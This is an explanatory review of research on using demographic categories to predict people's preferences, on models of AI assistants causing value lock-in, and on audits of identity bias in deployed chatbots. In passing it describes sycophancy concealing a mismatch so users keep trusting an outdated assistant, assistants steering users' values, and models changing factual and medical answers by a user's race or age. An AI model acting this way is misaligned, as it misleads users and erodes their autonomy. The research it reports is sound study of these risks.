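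Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with groups. Differences between groups largely cancel in an average over everybody, so knowing them should not help much. But a model given only the text will normally produce the same yes-or-no answer for every reader, so its average is 0 or 1, while the true share of offended readers is usually somewhere in between. Adding profiles makes the answers vary, which moves their average towards the middle even if the model predicts the groups' views incorrectly.

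Profiles also made the models expect more disagreement. The researchers had each model estimate what share of a broad public would find a text offensive. Without a profile, the models put the share below 10% for 37.1% of the texts. Adding a profile of one particular reader lowered that figure to 26.9%, closer to the true 16.8%.

The models were much worse at estimating the group shifts themselves. When they were given a profile but not told to reason about it, they predicted a shift of zero in the vast majority of cases. When told to reason about it, models that had not been trained on the ratings could sometimes tell that a group would react to a particular text differently than it usually does, but they beat chance by less than four percentage points. In another test, the researchers replaced a model's estimated shifts with shifts from randomly chosen texts, and some of its final predictions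 improved.

These results support using categories to check whether a chatbot offends people in one country more than in another, if the company has ratings from enough people in each. They give an assistant little reason to change its answer to one user because of that user's country or age.

### A person's own record

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared demographic categories with people's past ratings as predictors of how they would rate a text. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had given 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained four versions of Llama 3, a Meta language model, to predict each rating. The first received only the text. The second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. The third instead received the text and an arbitrary number for each rater, such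 as "unique identifier 72", so that it could learn during training how rater 72 tended to judge. The fourth received the text, the number and the demographic details.

When the researchers tested the models on new texts, but with raters whose other ratings had been used in training, the demographic details improved the predictions somewhat. Each rater's arbitrary number improved them much more, and adding the demographic details to the number did not improve them substantially further. The researchers then tested the models on people whose ratings had not been used in training. These people's numbers could not help because they had not appeared in the training data. The demographic details could still have helped, but they improved the predictions only negligibly.

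Orlikowski and colleagues found that the details had helped with familiar raters because some combinations are rare. In the data on intimacy, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with no education beyond high school. His details identify him as well as an ID number would, so a model could learn his personal habits from them without learning anything about other Black men in their thirties. Predictions improved most for raters with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for raters with common ones. An engineer who tested only on familiar users could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned about race and age.

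Results differ across studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details predicted individual ratings better than rater identifiers did. An identifier is useful only if the person has already given enough ratings to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

People's own judgments also help predict their tastes in things other than text. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. His model inferred a person's tastes from 10 to 20 judgments and then predicted their other judgments. For the attractiveness of faces, predictions from the population average had a correlation of 0.590 with actual ratings, and 20 of a person's own ratings raised it to 0.622. People disagreed more about art,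 where 100 ratings raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55.

Higashi also tried to work out people's categories from their tastes. In one face dataset, raters differed most in how much they preferred male or female faces, and the model captured this preference well. But when he used the inferred tastes to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation, he was right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In other datasets he could hardly recover sex, age or race. *ExpertIVS* (2026) describes a similar test with answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Language models guessed people's demographics from summaries of their values. Country was the easiest to guess, and average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the United Kingdom.

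Statistical association works in both directions, so if someone's tastes are weak evidence of their category, the category is also weak evidence of those tastes, at least in any pattern these models could detect.

Another problem with sorting people by category is that the dividing line can be arbitrary. In the art ratings, raters differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative works to abstract ones, and 28% leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole. Preferences varied continuously from one side to the other, so the 28% were not a distinct group. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same works, far fewer went against the majority. That could be a cultural difference, but Higashi points out that the two sets of raters may also have differed in age and in how they were recruited, and that they used different rating scales.

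### How much weight a group average deserves

A person's own choices are also unreliable evidence, as the repeated judgments in the experiment on personal profiles showed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people differ in stable ways in what they reward in AI answers, but that estimates of an individual participant's preferences reproduced poorly from one conversation to another. So a system should not ignore the group average after a single choice. How quickly it should stop relying on that average can be worked out with a short calculation from how noisy the choices are and how much members of the group differ.

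In the earlier example, taste for spicy food has a population average of 0 and a variance of 1. The category divides people into two equally large groups and explains 0.06 of the variance, so the group averages are +0.245 and −0.245, and the variance within each group is 0.94. Each choice the system observes equals the person's true taste plus random noise with a variance of 1.

The system knows the group average, m, and has seen n choices whose average is x. Each is an imperfect guide to the person's taste:

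- m is wrong by however much the person differs from the group, which has a variance of 0.94;
- x is wrong by the average of n random errors, which has a variance of 1/n.

The system combines them, giving the group average a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = w · m + (1 − w) · x

The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the estimate is

E = 0.94w² + (1 − w)² / n

The best weight makes E as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

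2 · 0.94w − 2(1 − w) / n = 0

Multiplying by n/2 turns this into 0.94nw = 1 − w, and therefore

w = 1 / (1 + 0.94n)

Putting this weight back into the formula for E gives the smallest error the system can achieve with the category:

E = 0.94 / (1 + 0.94n)

A system that doesn't know the category can do the same with the population average. The variance around that average is 1 instead of 0.94, so the system's smallest error is 1 / (1 + n). The table compares the two systems.

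| Choices seen | Weight on the group average | Error with the category | Error without it | Reduction due to the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.940 | 1.000 | 6% |
| 1 | 52% | 0.485 | 0.500 | 3% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.165 | 0.167 | 1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0476 | 0.3% |

The second row gives the category average a weight of 52%, but a system without the category would give the population average a weight of 50%. Both systems rely on an average because one choice is weak evidence. The category only slightly improves that average, so the 52% doesn't mean that the category supplies half of what the system knows.

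Suppose a user belongs to the group that likes spicy food more, but her first five choices average −1, which is well below the population average. The system estimates her taste as 0.18 × 0.245 + 0.82 × (−1), or about −0.78. Without the category, it would have estimated −0.83, so it should suggest something mild in either case.

With noisier choices, the group average stays useful for longer. If the noise had a variance of 4, the average should still get a weight of 46% after five choices and 18% after twenty. The 6% may also be too low for some tastes, because the 6.2% in D3CODE is a share of the variation in raw ratings, which includes noise. If half of that variation were noise, the category would explain about 12% of the variation in underlying taste. That would double the benefit of knowing the category, but it would still reduce error after five choices by only about 2%.

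*ExpertIVS* reaches a similar conclusion from its experiments, treating demographics as a starting point for guessing a person's answers when there is no direct evidence of their values. Using a category is therefore most justified when a user is new. But the system also has the least evidence to correct a wrong guess then, so asking the user a question or two may be better.

### Telling a model to answer as someone else

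The calculation assumes the system uses the true group average. In practice, developers often just tell a language model to answer as a woman or as a Black person would, and rely on whatever the model learned about that group in training.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether 23 models that anyone can download match a group's ratings more closely when given a demographic profile. The models rated the intimacy, offensiveness or politeness of texts on a five-point scale, with and without the profile in their instructions. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the ratings given by real members of the group. A perfect match scores 1, and a drop of 0.25 means that the model's ratings were, on average, one scale point further from the group's.

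Eleven of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were also trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. In the base models, profiles brought the ratings slightly closer to those of every group. In the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles brought these models' ratings closer to those of white people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. The ratings moved away from those of Asian people, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black people, for whom the score fell by 0.033.

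Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That description fits the results for race, but is less accurate for women, who are not a minority, and for people with graduate degrees. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women, or about a third of a scale point.

To find out why, the researchers compared how much real groups differ from the average rater with how much a profile changed the instruction-tuned models' answers. The figures below use a scale from 0 to 1.

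| Group and task | Real difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White people, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian people, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' predictions shifted in the right direction for Black people but exaggerated the difference by about half. For Asian people, the predictions shifted in the wrong direction. The models also predicted that women would be more easily offended than average, although the women in the data were not.

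A model's score can improve even if the model does not capture what a group thinks. Without profiles, the models underrated politeness, averaging 0.38 where people averaged 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

The benefit to majority groups also depended on the profile's wording. When the researchers presented the profile as the model's own answer in an interview ("I am White"), the instruction-tuned models matched people's ratings less closely for all sixteen groups. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but profiles did not help them more than they helped smaller models.

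In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models imitating members of a group sound more like those members or like outsiders imitating them. Ratings on a scale can't show this, so they collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then wrote 100 answers to each question for each identity.

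One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 had to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", although people with impaired vision have opinions about immigration for the same sorts of reasons as everyone else.

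Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text seldom records who wrote it. A passage containing the words "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who can see. Their results with names support this explanation. When they gave the models a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what Black participants had written. Names worked less well for white men and women.

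The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. The researchers sorted each answer into one of five options, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of them in 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one human participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output did not fix this, because the text turned into nonsense before its meaning varied as much as people's answers did. In the formula, a flattened imitation keeps the group shift but loses most of the individual remainder, which is the larger of the two.

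These models are now old, but the researchers expected both problems to last as long as developers trained models to produce likely text. The newer models that Yifan Wang and colleagues tested also predicted too much agreement. However, Angelina Wang and colleagues found no sign of misportrayal in their rating tasks, where changing the identity made little difference to the answers. Using imitated users to rate texts may therefore do less harm than using them to learn what life is like for a group.

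### What these experiments leave out

The studies of text are not fully independent, because Yifan Wang and colleagues, Orlikowski and colleagues, and Occhipinti and colleagues all used ratings from POPQUORN. A peculiarity of its raters could affect all three. Occhipinti and colleagues took their data from the same collection as Orlikowski and colleagues, and both studies had only American raters. A single category explained the most in D3CODE, which covers 21 countries. Categories may matter more when a system compares people across the world than when it compares Americans with one another.

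The categories are coarse, and some are missing. Occhipinti and colleagues removed non-binary people, Hispanic people and those over 70 because too few had rated the texts. The tests in the three datasets of offensive text did not include religion, caste or sexual orientation. Religion could matter a lot for some questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that when a model predicted the distribution of a whole country's answers, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the error by 0.199 on one set of questions but only 0.023 on another. Error was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and real distributions are identical. Adding education as well made hardly any difference.

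Judgments of how offensive a comment is also cover only a small part of what people value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. But some of those who asked for it wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought were being suppressed. They could all rate truthfulness equally highly and still disagree about which answer was truthful.

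None of these experiments repeated its measurement years later to see whether the link between category and preference had held, and the reversal in how American women and men vote shows that it may not. Suppose the two groups in the spicy-food example swap averages, but the system keeps using the old ones. Each stored average is now wrong by 0.49, which raises the squared error for a new user by 0.49², or 0.24, from 0.94 to 1.18. The system then does 18% worse than if it had never known the category. For a user with five recorded choices, the old average has a weight of only 18%, and the system does about 3% worse.

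## What mathematical models show about systems that slow change

A system with outdated information about people makes bad predictions. If people also take its advice, it can slow the changes that made its information outdated. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which values stop changing altogether. Assistants with memory are only a few years old, so nobody has been able to observe this slowing effect over decades. Researchers have studied it mainly with equations and simulations, which can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not how strong the effect is in practice.

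### An assistant that trails behind its user

Tomašev and colleagues represent a person's values as a position on 60 axes, each running from −1 to 1. For each axis, let V be the user's position, M the assistant's estimate of it, and E the position that would serve the user best in current social conditions. E shifts as those conditions change, for example when a population ages or an economy moves from farming to industry.

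At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience, which moves V a fraction w of the way towards E. The assistant's influence also moves V a fraction α of the way towards M:

new V = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V)

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends, but neither affects the population's average position when everyone faces the same environment.

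The default settings are λ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and the environment drifts by 0.002 per step. If it keeps drifting in one direction, the user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed as the environment, with the user a fixed distance behind it and the assistant a fixed distance behind the user. Each step, the assistant moves by λ times its distance from the user, so it must be 0.002/0.1, or 0.02, behind the user to keep up. It then pulls the user back by α × 0.02, or 0.002 per step, so the user needs a forward pull of 0.004 to advance by 0.002. The forward pull is w times the user's distance from the environment, so the user lags the environment by 0.004/0.05, or 0.08. Without AI influence, that lag would be 0.002/0.05, or 0.04.

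If v is the drift per step, the general formula is

user's lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

The harm depends on how strong the assistant's influence is relative to how fast it learns. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly (λ = 0.01), the user's lag grows to 0.44, more than a fifth of the axis.

The table gives these results along with three other quantities calculated from the same equations.

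| Setting | User's lag | Gap between user and assistant | Chance of using the assistant | Steps to halve the lag after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 14 |
| Default | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 32 |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 89 |
| Slow learning (λ = 0.01) | 0.44 | 0.20 | 82% | 217 |

The last column concerns sudden changes. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues shifted the environment by 0.8 all at once and counted the steps until the population was doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when the assistant had more influence, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After a larger shift of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained far behind for the rest of the simulation.

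They prove that in their model the effects of a shock always die away eventually, so lock-in here means a long delay, not a permanent halt. They describe the second population as trapped, but that simulation ended only 120 steps after the shock. That is too soon to expect a full recovery, because with α = 0.5 the remaining lag takes about 89 steps to halve.

### Agreeing while both are out of date

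In the model, people decide whether to rely on the assistant by how well its estimate matches their present values. The chance that they use it is exp(−5 × gap²), where the gap is the distance between user and assistant. The formula does not include the distance between the user and the environment. When influence rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's lag triples but the gap stays at 0.02, so the user still relies on the assistant almost all the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user sees no reason to switch because the assistant agrees with her.

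A slow-learning assistant has a larger mismatch, and use falls to 82%. That fall is a warning, but sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, can hide it. If sycophancy conceals nine tenths of the mismatch as the formula measures it, use rises again to 98%.

The equations capture only part of this trap. Tomašev and colleagues describe a cycle in which trust leads to more use and more use leads to more influence, but in the equations α stays the same however often people use the assistant. The assistant would therefore keep influencing someone who had stopped using it.

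Two extensions of the model lengthen the delay. In the first, the assistant also filters what the user learns about the world, as a search engine or news feed does. If half of the user's picture of the environment comes from the assistant's outdated estimate, the lag under the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In the second, institutions adapt to the average person's values, so people who change slowly also slow their institutions. If institutions move towards the average at the same rate as people learn from experience, society would change at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce, or a third with the default AI influence.

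### What the equations take for granted

The model defines E as the best position for the user, so falling behind it always counts as a loss. That makes sense if people are adjusting to longer lives or new kinds of work. But suppose a society turns against a religious minority, and E moves with it because hostility now brings social rewards. The model would then classify a user who remained tolerant as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful drift from useful drift, and that attachment to older values may sometimes protect people.

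This also complicates their proposed remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user is far from the environment while making the assistant learn faster. They show that both changes are needed. If only the influence falls, the assistant's estimate stays near the old values and pulls the user back once its influence returns. But the remedy would loosen a tolerant user's attachment to tolerance as readily as it would help someone adapt to a new job. It also requires the assistant to know E, and the researchers accept that a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signals.

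The model also assumes that influence only pulls people towards their own past, since M is a weighted average of earlier values. But in the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite as evidence of AI influence, the systems moved people towards new views. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant could also introduce a user to a way of life she had never heard of, which would speed up change.

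Their name for α, "alignment strength", is also misleading, as they concede in a footnote. In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what people want, but here α measures how much the assistant moves the user. The model therefore does not show that learning someone's values accurately causes lock-in. A higher λ makes the assistant's estimate more accurate and reduces the lag.

The worked figures depend on the environment moving steadily in one direction. In the simulations, it usually takes steps of the same size in random directions, which partly cancel out. Without AI influence or the model's other forces, these random steps would reduce the typical lag from 0.04 to about 0.006. Lock-in is therefore a greater concern for long trends, such as women's votes moving to the left, than for fashions that come and go.

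### Frozen values and frozen categories

Each user in the model belongs to one group for the whole simulation, and each group has its own local environment. In an extension, users can belong to several groups to different degrees, but those degrees stay fixed. No new groups appear. The model can therefore show users' values freezing, but not categories freezing.

A mathematical model can show a category becoming less informative while its members stay the same. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose best positions are +1 and −1. If the groups influence each other as strongly as people learn from experience, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If the developer's values lie halfway between the groups and also pull on everyone with the same strength, they settle at +1/4 and −1/4. An assistant could then infer much less than before about a person's values from their group, though each group's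 best position would be unchanged.

Suppose a profile form offers only "straight", "gay" and "bisexual", but 4% of its 10,000 users, or 400 people, would choose "asexual" if they could. Since the form requires an answer, 300 of them tick "straight" and 100 tick "bisexual".

| Label | Users who would choose it | Users the form records |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 9,000 | 9,300 |
| Gay | 300 | 300 |
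| Bisexual | 300 | 400 |
| Asexual | 400 | 0 |

The form would produce exactly the same records for a different population in which 9,300 people really would choose "straight", 300 "gay" and 400 "bisexual". No learning method can use those records to distinguish the two populations, however much data engineers collect or however often they retrain the system. If the share of asexual users doubled next year, the form would still record no asexual users.

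Testing would not reveal the error either. Engineers usually test a system on records held out of its training, and those records come from the same form. A system could predict every recorded label correctly and still be wrong about 4% of users. Faster learning reduces an assistant's lag in the equations for values, but it does not help here because the information never reaches the system. The US census has a similar gap, since many Hispanic people found no suitable box under "race".

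The records could also become more accurate only because people changed to fit them, as with the recipe suggestions for Hindu users. This would happen if years of being treated as straight led 100 of the 400 to accept that label.

This argument applies to a system that learns only from the form. Users may also leave questions blank, delete labels or mention being asexual in conversation, and a system that uses those signals could detect that something is missing. Asking people directly would be simpler. If engineers asked 100 randomly chosen users an open question, they would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one who wants the missing label.

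### Many users and one source of advice

So far each assistant has learned from one user. When a company trains a single model on everyone's conversations, the feedback loop is different because the model can pass one user's opinions on to all the others. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of people trying to estimate some quantity, each of whom makes fresh but imprecise observations. They tell an AI their beliefs, it combines them, and they use its answer to revise their own. They treat the answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions, so they count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count it again.

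Suppose there are n people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight a, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight b, where a weight of 1 means trusting a source as much as oneself. The group locks in a false belief if

n × a × b > 1

Old evidence is multiplied by the product on each trip around the loop. At 0.9, the old evidence fades and the group reaches the truth. At 1.1, it grows by 10% each time and soon outweighs any new observation, so the group becomes ever more confident in an early mistake.

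Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 people a and b need only exceed 0.1. But they note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so the condition may not hold for very large groups. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, n × a would equal 1 however many users there were. Lock-in would then require the much stronger condition b > 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than themselves. Some people may well do so on some subjects.

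The quantity in this model has a fixed true value, while the environment in the Tomašev model changes constantly. A fixed true value suits questions of fact, but a question such as how much respect to show one's parents may have no true value. The result would then mean that the opinions people happened to hold early on could settle the question for everyone.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then used the summary to revise their views, following instructions about how much to trust it. On each of four topics, such as whether a declining population benefits the young, the group converged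 near one end of the range of opinion.

On another topic, the reputation of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and converged near 0.9. Plain averaging would have left the group near the middle, so the shift probably came from how this particular model summarises arguments or gives way to them. The simulation also gave the group no new evidence about any topic. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of humans and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

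### What chat logs add

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over roughly a year. They removed messages that looked automated, had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, and arranged the concepts in a tree with related ones on neighbouring branches. They counted diversity as high when two concepts picked at random tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

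Over the year, diversity on those subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If models learn from users and then influence them, diversity might begin to fall faster each time a new version replaces an old one. On the study's main measure, the trend just after each of three such updates turned downwards compared with the trend just before. Other measures mostly agreed, but were ambiguous about one of the updates. An analysis that tracked the most active 1% of users over time pointed towards lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

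The comparison relies on everything else changing smoothly around the update. An election or the start of a school term at about the same time could also change the trend. People who found the chatbot repetitive may have left, and users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap. The researchers discuss these problems, say they are not certain why diversity dropped, and call their evidence preliminary.

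Another explanation, which does not involve a loop, is that a new version may be better at some tasks or refuse more requests. People would then ask it about different things even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. A narrower range of subjects in someone's messages also does not show that their values have changed. For example, a person can ask only about tax law all year and keep the same religious beliefs.

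Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen people. This could show whether the answers change what people go on to say, though following the effect through the training of the next model would take much longer. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reports that the full loop, in which people's more uniform behaviour trains the next model, is still unstudied. It adds that engineers can keep AI-written text out of their training data but cannot make people's behaviour independent of AI again. The same would be true of identity labels, because a user may choose a new label freely but only after years of suggestions based on the previous label.

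### Learning from nine centuries of text

One possible way to avoid lock-in is to learn how values have changed before. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and speeches dating from 1221 to 2022 for *ProgressGym*, an earlier project with the same lead researcher. They retrained two sizes of Llama 3 on the texts from each century, producing 18 "historical" models. They used these models to represent the people of each century and described the models' values on 19 scales.

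Three tests evaluated alignment methods. In the first, a method had to track values as they changed over the centuries. The second rewarded it for predicting the values of later centuries. The third simulated lock-in directly by retraining the historical models on the AI's answers, so that the models and the AI influenced each other. Some methods realigned the AI to the latest century, while others projected past trends into the future.

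Projecting trends brought little benefit. On the test of anticipation, the best method that only kept up with change scored 31.7 out of 45, and the best that projected trends scored 31.3. On the test with mutual influence, the best scores were 38.6 and 39.0, respectively. The results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, do not show that a system can foresee moral change.

The researchers found that the historical models reflected trends in values only to a limited extent, so the models are a doubtful guide to the past. Nearly all the texts are in English, and a single model had to represent everyone who lived in a century. Llama 3 was also trained on modern text before it was trained on any of the old books.

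The way the researchers cleaned the texts is a particular problem for identity categories, because they had a language model correct scanning errors and translate old or foreign passages into modern English. If it turned a medieval "sodomite" into a "homosexual", or kept "effeminate" where the writer meant a womaniser, the historical models would have learned modern categories as if they were old ones. The researchers also removed questions that depended on recent terms, which makes the centuries comparable but hides the arrival of new ideas. A new moral concept is missing from the 19 scales, just as "asexual" is missing from the form. The researchers acknowledge that their approach can strengthen or weaken existing moral concepts, but that how new ones emerge remains an open problem.

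*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym among a growing number of methods meant to track gradual changes in norms instead of relying on a snapshot. Other researchers have since built better historical models by training them on old text from the start. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models, with training texts that end between 1875 and 1930. They avoid much of the contamination from modern text, but *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can represent the past, warns that a model of texts may not represent the minds of the people who wrote them.

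So far, we may learn more about people today than about people in the past from models with only historical knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) studied the common belief that people used to be more moral. Among its 240 participants, talking to a model with only historical knowledge weakened this belief compared with talking to a modern one.

### Judging the whole path

If nobody can predict how values will change, designers could instead limit how an assistant affects them as they change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating preferences as a trajectory over time. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (lasting commitments about what sort of person to be) and abstract values. A single entry under "religion" could not record all the preferences of a woman who is leaving her parents' religion and no longer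 wants to be a believer, but still wants its holiday food and values its charity.

In their framework, the next state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs depends on the current state of all three, what the AI does, and how designers have arranged the interaction. A drop-down list of identities is part of that arrangement, so the framework can represent the list's own influence, which the Tomašev equations leave out.

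Kanwal and Tran suggest that an assistant should try to improve a person's well-being only in ways that meet five conditions:

- it does not set the layers of the person's preferences against each other;
- the person, looking back at the end, would endorse the path;
- it changes the person's preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed;
- it does not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate;
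- when it is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open.

Designers apply the limit on influence by comparing the person's expected preferences with the assistant to those expected under a baseline, such as having no assistant. Slowing a change counts as influence, just as causing one does. In the Tomašev model, a user with the default assistant ends up 0.04 further behind than a user without AI influence, and a user with the slow-learning assistant ends up 0.40 further behind. A limit of 0.1 at any one time would allow the first assistant and rule out the second. Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on total influence over time. A steady difference of 0.04 adds up to 4 after 100 steps, so even a small constant delay would eventually exceed any fixed limit on the total.

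Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, how strictly to limit changes to them, and which baseline to measure those changes from. The baseline is especially hard to choose when discrimination has shaped what people want. For example, a young woman whose family and teachers have always treated engineering as work for men might never consider it without an assistant. If that is the baseline, an assistant that mentions engineering among her options moves her away from it, and a strict limit would count this against the assistant. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem and accept that intervention may sometimes be necessary to protect a person's agency.

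Asking her to look back in ten years would not fully solve the problem. If she became an engineer, she would probably be glad that the assistant had mentioned engineering. But if the assistant had steered her away from it, she might also be content, because the assistant would have helped shape the preferences she used to judge the outcome.

Kanwal and Tran describe a rule that Micah Carroll and colleagues considered as a way to avoid choosing among a person's past, present and future preferences. The rule lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that an AI following it would often do nothing. An assistant could not mention engineering to the young woman, for example, if there were any chance she would come to wish it hadn't.

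## What deployed assistants assume about users, and the rules they follow

Auditors test whether identity categories affect a deployed assistant's answers by sending the same request many times and changing only a cue to who the user is, such as a name, a dialect or a note in the assistant's memory. The differences are usually small on average but can be large for particular groups and models. In most of these tests, no one asked for an answer tailored to their identity.

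### A name at the start of a conversation

People seldom tell an assistant outright which categories they belong to. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT and flagged 428,865 as revealing something personal. Only about 0.3% of those stated the user's gender, and 0.1% a sexual orientation. Names are a more common clue, because people often include them when asking for help with an email.

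OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes an early large test of whether users' names affect ChatGPT's answers. Researchers compared its answers to users with different names and used GPT-4o to judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The quality of the answers did not depend on the name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases, rising to around 1% for older models on some subjects. Open-ended requests produced them most often. When asked for a story, ChatGPT gave users with female-sounding names more female protagonists, which some of those users may have liked. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race, so its low count of racial stereotypes is less reliable.

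OpenAI now runs a harder version on new models. A user says "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and then asks for something like a fairytale. The test uses over 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in the older GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in biased answers between male and female names in ordinary use. In April 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. It considers GPT-5.5 level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so there is no clear trend. Dividing by ten is a rough correction, but it does not affect comparisons between models. A greater weakness is that prompts chosen to expose an old model's bias may miss new kinds of bias.

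### Dialects, past conversations and stored profiles

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used whole conversations as the cue. They took 8,011 real chats between 1,396 people and various language models, and added the same factual questions to the end of each. The questions included whether an employee could refuse to let an employer track their phone, whether a symptom needed medical attention, and what starting salary to expect. Each question contained all the information needed to answer it, so the answer should not have depended on who was asking.

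Users' identities affected the answers of both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on slightly under half of the medical questions, and was more likely overall to send Black users to a doctor. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be told to see a doctor about the same symptom. Both models suggested lower salaries to most non-white groups than to white users, but the largest average gap between groups was just over $400. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men.

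The effect may be less serious than "half of the questions" suggests. That figure counts every statistically detectable difference, and with thousands of conversations, even small differences are detectable. The researchers also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. And people from different groups may have talked about different subjects beforehand, so some of the effect could come from the subject rather than the model's guess about the person.

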